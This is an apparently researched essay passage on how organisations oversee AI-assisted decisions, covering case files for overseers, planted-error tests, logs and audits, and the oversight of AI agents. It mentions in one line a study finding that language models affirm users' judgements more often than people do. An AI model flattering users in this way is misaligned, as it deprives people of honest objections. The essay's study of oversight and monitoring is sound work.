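- the tools that it called, with what it sent them and what they returned
- the version and settings of the model and any other software involved
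- the results of tests on that version.

These records are most conclusive about what a system did not use. If the doctor's letter never reached the model, the recommendation cannot reflect what was in it, even if the trace includes a statement that all the medical evidence was weighed. A record that the letter did reach the model doesn't show that it made any difference. The office can check by removing the letter and running the file again, as long as the supplier still offers the same version of the model. Broader tests can measure, for example, how often that version changes its recommendation when only the claimant's neighbourhood changes.

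Keeping everything may be impractical. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider a bank that uses AI agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would cost too much. If an office has to choose, it should prioritize keeping the inputs and versions over the reasoning traces, because it can test a recommendation without the trace and would need the inputs to test the trace anyway.

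## What should an overseer be given, and how can oversight be tested?

The information an overseer needs depends on which failures she is supposed to catch. A loan officer can spot a wrong date in one applicant's file, but she is unlikely to notice that a model underrates a whole group of applicants.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding who should watch for what. The framework's task layer contains the work itself. For a lender, this means the loan decision, the scoring system, the officer who uses it and the rules she follows. The oversight layer contains the people who watch this work for risks and intervene, along with their tools, authority and time. One person can have a role in both layers.

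They divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the organisation's contracts. A template then asks how the overseers of each kind monitor the work, assess risks, decide and intervene. A lender might fill it in like this for Nadia, the applicant whose refusal rested partly on a wrong starting date for her job:

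| | Loan officer (real-time) | Model analyst (systemic) | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Each recommended refusal | Corrections, refusals and defaults each month | Complaints and a sample of refusal letters |
| Assess risk | Is a fact about Nadia wrong or missing? | Does the same fault affect other applicants? | Did the lender give anyone false reasons? |
| Decide | Approve, refuse or ask for a document | Repair the fault or suspend the system | Decide whether past refusals need another look |
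| Intervene | Correct the date and run the score again | Fix the way the system reads job records | Reopen the affected cases |

Nadia's date was wrong because her employer had changed its name, so the system has probably made the same mistake about her colleagues. If the officer corrects only Nadia's file, the lender will keep refusing them. The analyst may not find the fault unless the officer reports it.

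Gaube and colleagues tried the template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The study did not test whether organisations that fill in the template catch more errors.

The framework also has three goals, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the officer takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for instance because an applicant's credit history is all from abroad. Error detection means that she recognises wrong recommendations and overrides them. Synergy means that she also accepts the right ones, and that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A lender should choose its goal before it designs the officer's screen, because she needs much more information to find a wrong recommendation than to take over an application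 that the system failed to score.

### A case file for a refused loan

Suppose the lender wants its officers to detect errors. Nadia scored 145 out of a required 200, and the system recommends refusing her. Her case file could contain eight items:

| Item | Nadia's file | Error it could reveal | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | The five scored factors and the value recorded for each | The officer counts a fact that the score already reflects | Yes, in sales forecasting |
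| Inputs missing | No employment records from before the spring | The system treated a gap in the records as a new job | None; a reasonable proposal |
| Source documents | Her contract, payslips and loan statements, each linked to a factor | A wrong starting date, or a debt she has repaid | Some |
| Main reasons | Time in current job and debt | A low score that rests on a doubtful fact | Mixed |
| Uncertainty | 11 of 40 past borrowers with similar scores defaulted | A firm refusal that rests on thin data | Some |
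| Similar past cases | Two refused applicants from the same company | A mistake that the system keeps making | Unfavourable |
| Known failure conditions | "Job dates are unreliable if the employer has changed its name" | A fault that the lender already knows about | Indirect |
| Strongest argument against refusal | "The same employer account has paid her for six years" | An error the officer would not have looked for | Mixed |

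The officer opens the contract and finds that Nadia started her job six years ago. If the correct date adds 40 points, Nadia has 185, which is still too few. An officer who had seen only the top reason might stop there. But the loan statement shows that Nadia repaid one of her debts in August. Removing that debt adds another 20 points, and she passes with 205.

In the forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, listing the inputs cut people's errors by a quarter. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people accepted fewer wrong answers from a language model if the answers listed sources, though they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that the sources were good, so a list of bad ones might have reassured people just as much. A link that opens the payslip at the right line would make checking easier than a list of document names.

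*First Impressions* (2026) cites research suggesting that displaying a model's confidence can help people calibrate their trust in it. The lender's estimated default rate is uncertain because the lender has lent to few people with scores as low as Nadia's. With 11 defaults among 40 borrowers, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 43%. The officer should see the number of borrowers as well as the number of defaults.

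Similar past cases can mislead an overseer. Warren and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which explanations that used examples did little to help people judge claims and could lead them to follow wrong advice. In Nadia's file, the officer might treat the two earlier refusals as precedents when the system had made the same mistake in all three cases. Showing whether anyone had checked those refusals would help.

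The evidence for listing failure conditions is indirect. In the apartment-price experiments, a note that an apartment was unusual helped people correct large mistakes. Arguments for and against an answer looked promising in the exam experiment, but their advantage could have been due to chance. These studies tested single items on very different tasks, so they cannot show that all eight together would help a loan officer. A loan officer might even miss the important line in a long file, so it would be sensible to put the failure warning and the documents at the top.

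An officer also needs a way to correct the errors she finds. In October 2024, Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, introduced a border system whose users could not amend wrong records. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, there was no dedicated way to report mistakes, and the department told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. The inaccurate records led border staff to wrongly detain people for extra checks. The Home Office later set up a temporary reporting system, through which staff had raised more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026. The department removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

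### Seventy-two seconds per case

Suppose an officer receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she never takes a break, she has 72 seconds per case, enough to read 300 words at 250 words a minute. Nadia's case file could easily be that long, and the officer would then have no time left to open a payslip.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can do 48 a day, and the lender needs nine officers for 400 cases. It could instead keep one officer and choose which cases she checks properly. Thirty proper checks take five hours of her eight-hour day. That leaves 29 seconds for each of the other 370 cases, which is enough to notice a warning but rarely enough to find an error nobody has flagged. The lender would do better to treat those 370 as automated decisions, and protect the applicants in some other way, instead of recording them as human reviews.

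Choosing cases is closer to what people in the grading workshops preferred. Faas and colleagues report that participants had better experiences when they focused on borderline answers, or used their knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points. But a lender that reviews only suspicious cases will never find the errors its warnings miss, so some of the 30 should be a random sample of the rest.

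An overseer with more time may also do the task themselves instead of using the AI system. When Warren and colleagues piloted their fact-checking task without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the system. That may produce a good decision, but the organisation is then paying a person to do the whole task as well as paying for the system.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

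An officer who forms her own view before seeing the recommendation has something to compare it with. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement. These participants were not judges or officials, and each saw only one wrong assessment, so the size of the effect in an office is uncertain.

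Judging first does not stop people from deferring when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of the trials where they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% of those where they were most confident. Deferring when unsure is sensible if confidence reflects accuracy, but a new employee may be unsure even when she is right.

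A system could also show its recommendation only when doing so is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would miss a court date or commit another crime. Everyone made an estimate first. Some then always saw an algorithm's prediction, while others saw it only when a second program predicted that it would improve their estimate, which happened in 37% of cases. On a score where 1 is perfect, people without advice got 0.719, those who always saw the prediction got 0.770 and those who saw it selectively got 0.781. The algorithm alone got about 0.80.

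Selective advice produced a small gain but changed the mix of errors. False alarms fell from 38% to 23% among defendants who did not violate their release terms, but missed violations rose from 42% to 51% among those who did. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse. The design also reverses the usual roles, since the software determines when the person needs correcting, and she cannot catch mistakes in recommendations she never sees.

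### The Home Office's immigration tool

An overseer who notices an error must also be able to act on it, and the effort this takes can discourage her. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its immigration enforcement staff should consider for action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

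Suppose an official has 72 seconds per case and must write an explanation whenever she rejects the tool's recommendation. If the explanation takes three minutes, each rejection uses up the time for two and a half other cases. She might then accept a recommendation because it is quicker, even if she does not trust the tool.

The Home Office gave its answer to the ICO, the data protection regulator, which published it in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The department described IPIC as a rules-based tool that was not trained on data. It said the tool only makes recommendations, which staff may accept or reject. It said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official must still enter it in another system. The department also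 checks a random sample of the data and rules each year.

The second step and the absence of targets are real safeguards. But the published answer does not address the extra effort needed to reject a recommendation, and the yearly check, as described, tests the tool rather than the officials' decisions. The ICO accepted the department's account of IPIC, but it was deciding whether the department could keep information secret, not whether officials review the recommendations properly.

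In August 2025, Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* asked the regulator to investigate IPIC and a second tool for "design nudges" that encourage acceptance, among other complaints. Privacy International quoted lawyers for people in immigration detention, who said officials sometimes accepted recommendations without recording any reasons. In response to a new report criticising IPIC and other tools, the Home Office said in October 2026 that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

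Asking staff to explain rejections is useful because their explanations show the people who maintain a tool where it goes wrong. An office can keep this benefit by asking staff to briefly record the fact that decided the case, whether they accept or reject the tool's output. It should also give them equal time to reverse either choice. If staff must give reasons for acceptances, they could soon start copying phrases, so someone would have to compare a sample of these reasons with the files.

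### Planting errors

The most direct way to test oversight is to give overseers some recommendations that the organisation knows are wrong. Suppose the lender takes 200 old applications with verified facts and changes a fact in 40 of them, such as a starting date or a debt, so that the system recommends the wrong decision. An officer then reviews all 200, mixed together, under normal conditions.

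| Officer's response | Right recommendation (160) | Wrong recommendation (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 152 | 18 |
| Overrides | 8 | 22 |

Mishra and colleagues count the same four outcomes in their experiment. The officer's correct override rate is 55% (22 of 40), and her wrong override rate is 5% (8 of 160). The lender needs both rates because an officer who catches errors can still introduce more than she corrects. In this test, the officer reduces errors from 40 to 26.

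Her rates might be different in ordinary work, because she may check more carefully when one file in five is wrong than when one in fifty is. The lender should therefore plant errors sparingly over a longer period. A precise estimate will take time, since even with 40 planted errors, her true rate of correct overrides could plausibly lie between 40% and 70%. Pooling the results of several officers gives a more precise estimate for the team but can hide an officer who catches almost no errors.

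The value of the test also depends on which errors the lender plants. A swapped digit is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, but officers who catch swapped digits may still miss that the model gives too much weight to short tenancies. The lender also needs to know the right answer for each case it uses. It can work out what the system would have recommended with the correct date, but it cannot know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it plants errors among live cases, it must remove them before anyone sends a letter.

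A low catch rate can have more than one cause. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on that judgment. The lender can test these separately by asking the officer to mark privately which recommendations she doubts. If she doubts 30 of the 40 wrong ones but overrides only 22, better explanations will not help with the other eight, because she already doubted them. The lender should find out whether she lacked the authority, the time or the confidence to defend an override.

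Gaube and colleagues warn that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, partly because the law's criteria are hard to measure. A planted-error test gives a regulator an overseer's catch rate to consider as well as the job description, but it can't establish what rate is good enough.

### Blind second review

Planted errors test for faults that somebody thought of. To look for other faults, the lender can give a random sample of finished cases to a second officer who sees neither the recommendation nor the first officer's decision.

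Suppose one officer sees the system's recommendations and follows them in 98 of 100 cases, while a second officer, deciding the same cases without seeing them, reaches the system's conclusion in only 85. The recommendations probably influenced the first officer, but they may have improved her decisions. A third person with the full file and more time should therefore examine the cases on which the two officers disagreed.

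The lender should also have two officers review some cases blind. If they disagree with each other in 12 cases out of 100, a similar rate of disagreement with the system may reflect hard cases rather than a bad model. Even full agreement would not prove that the decisions were right, because every reviewer may rely on the same incorrect record. Calling a few employers could reveal mistakes that rereading the record would not.

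### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Organisations can easily count overrides, so they may be tempted to use the count as evidence. Here are three offices that each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them:

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

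All three offices have an override rate of 2%. Office A's review is perfect, Office B misses nine errors in ten, and Office C would do better without any review. A high rate is no more informative, because staff could be rejecting good recommendations.

Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a tool that prison officials in Catalonia use to assess whether inmates will reoffend. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be deferring blindly, but these figures are not enough to show it. The 3.2% covers all the tool's assessments, including the low-risk ones, which could be much more accurate, and an 18% risk might be high compared with that of other inmates. A better reason for concern is that the officials do not see the 18% figure when they use the tool, so they may take "high risk" to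 mean that an inmate will probably reoffend.

Overseers may also agree with an AI system without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures cannot distinguish people who follow a system from people who would have reached the same answer anyway. Recording a first judgement helps, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people decide, see the advice and decide again. If a loan officer first decided to approve 50 applicants whom the system recommended refusing, then changed her mind about 48 after seeing its advice, the lender knows which 48 files to examine.

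### What a log must show

Months later, someone may have to establish what an overseer saw and could have done. Besides the inputs and the model version, the lender would need to record:

- the screen as the officer saw it, including any warning or confidence figure
- her first judgement, if she made one before seeing the recommendation
- the documents she opened
- her decision and the fact that decided it
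- whether she had authority to override, and until when an override would have taken effect.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) suggests a similar list for a doctor who overrides an AI system. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards. If the lender redesigns its screen in June and keeps no copy of the old one, it cannot show in September what the officer saw in May.

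A log can be unaltered and include every event, yet not show whether the overseer could have rejected a recommendation. Suppose it shows that the recommendation appeared at 14:03:10, the officer clicked "accept" at 14:04:22 and the refusal went out a second later. If overrides needed a manager's approval and the only manager was away until Monday, the officer had no usable alternative to accepting, but the log doesn't show that.

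Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can settle a factual question about oversight only if it identifies events in the terms the question uses and includes the connection between them that the answer depends on. For example, to establish whether someone could have intervened, the record must show who had the authority to intervene and how long they had to use it.

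The connection is especially easy to lose when several AI agents work together. In Janssen's example, one agent may read confidential documents about a business deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that both did only what they had permission to do, but not whether information from the documents reached the traders, which the rules forbid. To show that, the log would have to trace where the content of the messages came from.

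Janssen presents this as a minimum. A record that meets it can still be false or selective, and a record that an officer opened a payslip does not prove that she read it. The claim is also close to true by definition, since nobody can recover a fact from a log that omits it, so its practical value depends on how often real logs omit such facts. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts the same cases, with more detailed records for each successive group, and count how many questions each group answers correctly, but has not yet reported results. A lender can try a small version now by giving the log of an old refusal to someone who was not involved and asking whether the officer could have stopped the refusal.

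## When is case-by-case oversight the wrong safeguard?

A lender that plants errors in the recommendations its officers review may find that they miss most of them, no matter how often it redesigns their screen. It then has to ask whether checking recommendations one at a time is a good way to protect applicants. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) concluded that such checking usually isn't a good safeguard for government decisions.

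### Green's objections

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks people cannot reliably provide any of the kinds of oversight these policies describe. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign off on them. Staff with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. As for meaningful involvement, Green found that explanations did not help people use predictions better and that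 training did not eliminate automation bias.

Oversight policies can do harm when they make a flawed system look safe. An agency can buy a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone and answer its critics by pointing to the person who reviews the results. Green finds this reasoning in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. But a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough and whether it should affect sentences at all.

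Blame also shifts to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The software's suppliers blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The operators were what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green thinks their accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job, though he doesn't excuse them entirely.

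Green's claim about what people can do now looks too sweeping. He acknowledged that hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and the Swedish screening trial has since shown that a well-designed division of work can succeed. But the Swedish result supports his remedy, because researchers tested the arrangement instead of assuming it would work. He also argues that even perfect overseers would lend legitimacy to systems that are unjust in themselves. If a city objects to mass surveillance, for example, neither correcting every false match nor testing the overseers can settle the dispute, because it is about the system's purpose.

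### Approval before use

Green would make an agency justify a system before using it. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a "red line", such as facial recognition by the police, which he would ban. If it doesn't, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
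| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

In a benefits office, it takes little discretion to check whether two dates on a form match but a lot to judge whether a claimant meant to deceive. If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Developers would test the combination with lay people, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and the agency would keep monitoring it in use.

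The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where surveillance technology for city departments requires a public discussion and then the council's approval.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. But a council's approval can make a bad system look safe, just as a caseworker's signature can. Councillors with an hour to consider a 90-page report may understand it no better than the caseworker understands a score of 0.82. Publishing the test results helps because critics can examine them. However, Green offers no evidence of how well his two stages would work together.

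### Institutions built on distrust

Johann Laux shares Green's demand for evidence but starts from how overseers fail, through incompetence or bad incentives. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, with elections, courts and divided powers, and Laux applies the same idea to oversight. An institution should justify its oversight arrangements, publish how well they work and let people challenge them. It should also divide powers between bodies, have groups make some decisions and rotate outside auditors so that they don't depend on one client. These principles can conflict, since an auditor who moves on takes experience with them. Laux also warns that tests can give a false sense of certainty about values such as fairness, where people disagree about what a good result is.

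Group decisions can greatly reduce the number of errors left after review. The overseer who corrected 40% of a system's 200 errors but overrode 3% of its 9,800 right answers left 414 errors. Suppose instead that three such overseers review every answer separately, and the office overrides the system only if at least two of them want to. They correct only 35% of the errors but override just 0.26% of the right answers, so about 156 errors remain, fewer than the 200 there would be without review.

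The calculation assumes that the three people make unrelated mistakes. If they all see the same misleading screen, they will often make the same mistakes, and the office will still pay three salaries. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but combining two judgments helps less than combining three. Laux suggests adding a third person if the aim is greater competence.

### The people around the overseer

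Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics there was a real loop, in which a machine's sensors sent information to a controller and the controller sent instructions back. They see no such return path in most decision systems. They think the phrase hides what the person does and, like "greenwashing", makes a product look better without disclosing its faults. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the person helps train the system or make decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is for that effect.

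Those questions are more useful than the quarrel with the metaphor. Baum and Laux's definitions hold despite that quarrel, because they depend on what happens if the person does nothing. An organisation can also set up a way to report errors back to the people who maintain the system, as when a loan officer reports Nadia's wrong starting date and an analyst repairs the system.

That repair requires two people to talk to each other. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that an overseer's expertise depends on her relationships with colleagues, developers and the people her decisions affect. AI may weaken these relationships. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, so a caseworker who consults a chatbot instead of a colleague may hear fewer objections. The theory is plausible, but Banks does not compare how many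 errors well-connected and isolated overseers catch.

### The case for checking every decision

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who talks to a student who keeps failing, learns about a difficulty such as caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines. Tests of a system's overall accuracy can easily miss such cases. Suppose a benefits system assesses 10,000 claimants and misjudges all five who have just fled a violent partner. If it makes 200 errors in total, it is 98% accurate, and fixing those five would raise its accuracy only to 98.05%.

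The evidence partly supports this argument. The student advisers in Georgia and the emergency doctors used knowledge that the algorithms lacked. But discretion also let judges treat Black defendants more harshly. The teacher discovered the problem by talking to the student, whereas a caseworker who only rereads the file will miss the violent partner too. The example supports talking to the affected person more than taking a second look at a score.

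Corrêa and colleagues also value oversight because it means a person can answer for a decision. Relying on later appeals has a serious weakness because, as Green points out, people must ask for a review after the harm has begun, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Only 18% of the Medicare nursing-home denials described earlier were appealed. But an overseer who silently approves a denial doesn't give the patient anyone to address either. A benefits office could instead send the claimant its proposed refusal with reasons, keep paying for two weeks and have a caseworker read the reply.

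Reviewing an AI system's work may not keep staff in practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When the advice later turned out to be wrong, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. An office that wants to preserve skill should have its staff decide some cases without the system, which would also supply the blind reviews described earlier.

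### When the volume doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The company's total rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

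The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give roughly the following picture:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
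| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The share of changes that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may fare differently.

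The study gives some reason to think that an organisation can safely drop part of its human review when somebody notices mistakes and the organisation can reverse them. Users complain when a program breaks, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell that a system misread her CV, so a low rate of reversals would be much weaker evidence in hiring.

### What can a person review when an agent acts?

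Financial regulators have begun to doubt that people can check every output. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. On this view, checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI, and a firm must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

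Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. An FSB consultation that month listed six forms of human oversight, including approving every decision and reviewing only exceptions, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Firms would choose among them based on the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use.

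Making someone responsible for a process is not enough to expose its errors. At roundtables in February (Bank of England, 2026), several participants said that firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way as generative AI and agents spread. An accountable executive will therefore need other evidence that the process works.

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that processes each claim in 200 steps, such as requesting documents, updating records and drafting letters. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one per claim is 63%. A caseworker who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need an hour and 40 minutes per claim, and would probably stop reading long before the end.

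She could approve the agent's plan at the start, but the plan will not show that the agent later misread a payslip. She could approve only the steps that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment. Requiring approval there is sensible, but if the request says only "stop payment: undeclared income", she again has only a conclusion, now based on up to 199 steps she has not seen. She needs the payslip, a list of the records the agent changed, and a note of anything it looked for but did not find.

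### Limits set in advance

Some actions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can set how sensitive the system is and change the setting after seeing how it performs. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. The person judges whether the limits on all future decisions are tight enough, rather than whether one decision was acceptable. This is oversight only if someone can revise the limits during the system's life, because otherwise the limits are just part of its design.

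A benefits office could forbid its agent from cutting any payment by more than 10%, acting on income data over three months old, or changing more than 50 claims a day. Such limits work however fast the agent makes decisions, and they contain the damage when the system fails. But they don't protect a claimant from a wrong decision that falls within them, such as a mistaken 9% cut. The cap of 50 will also sometimes delay a correction that would have helped someone.

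### Audits of many decisions

An audit can reveal patterns that no single case file shows, such as a system wrongly refusing one group twice as often as another. But it usually examines decisions after they have taken effect. If an audit in November finds that 6% of the payments stopped since January should have continued, some claimants have already gone ten months without money. The audit helps them only if the office reopens their cases and pays what it owes.

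Audits also miss rare faults. Suppose an auditor checks a random 500 of 10,000 decisions. The sample will almost certainly include a fault that affects 500 people, but it has about a 60% chance of missing one that affects only ten. Complaints can reveal some of these faults, so auditors should read complaints as well as draw random samples.

### Four kinds of decision

| Kind of decision | Example | Main safeguard | What the individual also needs |
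|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and grave | Taking a child into care | People decide on the full file | A hearing before the decision |
| Frequent and reversible | Sorting routine enquiries | Audits and easy correction | A quick way to report a mistake |
| Too fast for review | Emergency braking | Tests and limits set in advance | Compensation for any harm |
| Cheaply checked | Finding a missing signature | A check of every output | A way to point out what the check missed |

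Case-by-case judgement is most valuable for rare and grave decisions. An authority that makes 40 such decisions a year can spend days on each, and 40 outcomes are too few to show whether an algorithm is reliable. The authority should use an algorithm only if good evidence from elsewhere shows that it improves decisions like these. The people deciding should form their own views before seeing the algorithm's output.

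A frequent decision should count as reversible only if the harm it causes before it is corrected can also be undone. An office can restore a wrongly stopped benefit after three weeks, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. If the office keeps paying until the dispute is over, the decision is much easier to reverse, and audits with quick correction may protect people better than a hurried reviewer who checks each case.

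When a decision happens too fast for a person to review, appointing someone to oversee it mostly provides someone to blame. The organisation should put the money it would spend on an overseer into testing, and compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault.

Where volume is high, case-by-case oversight is best used for quick checks. If software can do these checks, the organisation may not need an overseer for them. Someone still has to make sure that the checks cover the right thing, since a form can be fully signed and still state a false income.

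Decisions to stop benefits on suspicion of fraud are hard to oversee case by case because they are both frequent and serious. One solution is to let the system clear claims but never refuse them. Suppose it clears 9,500 of 10,000 claims and flags the other 500. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each flagged claim, examining its documents and the claimant's reply, needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The office can audit a sample of the cleared claims for missed fraud. If it cannot spare the four weeks to review the flagged claims, it should not use the flags to stop anyone's payments.
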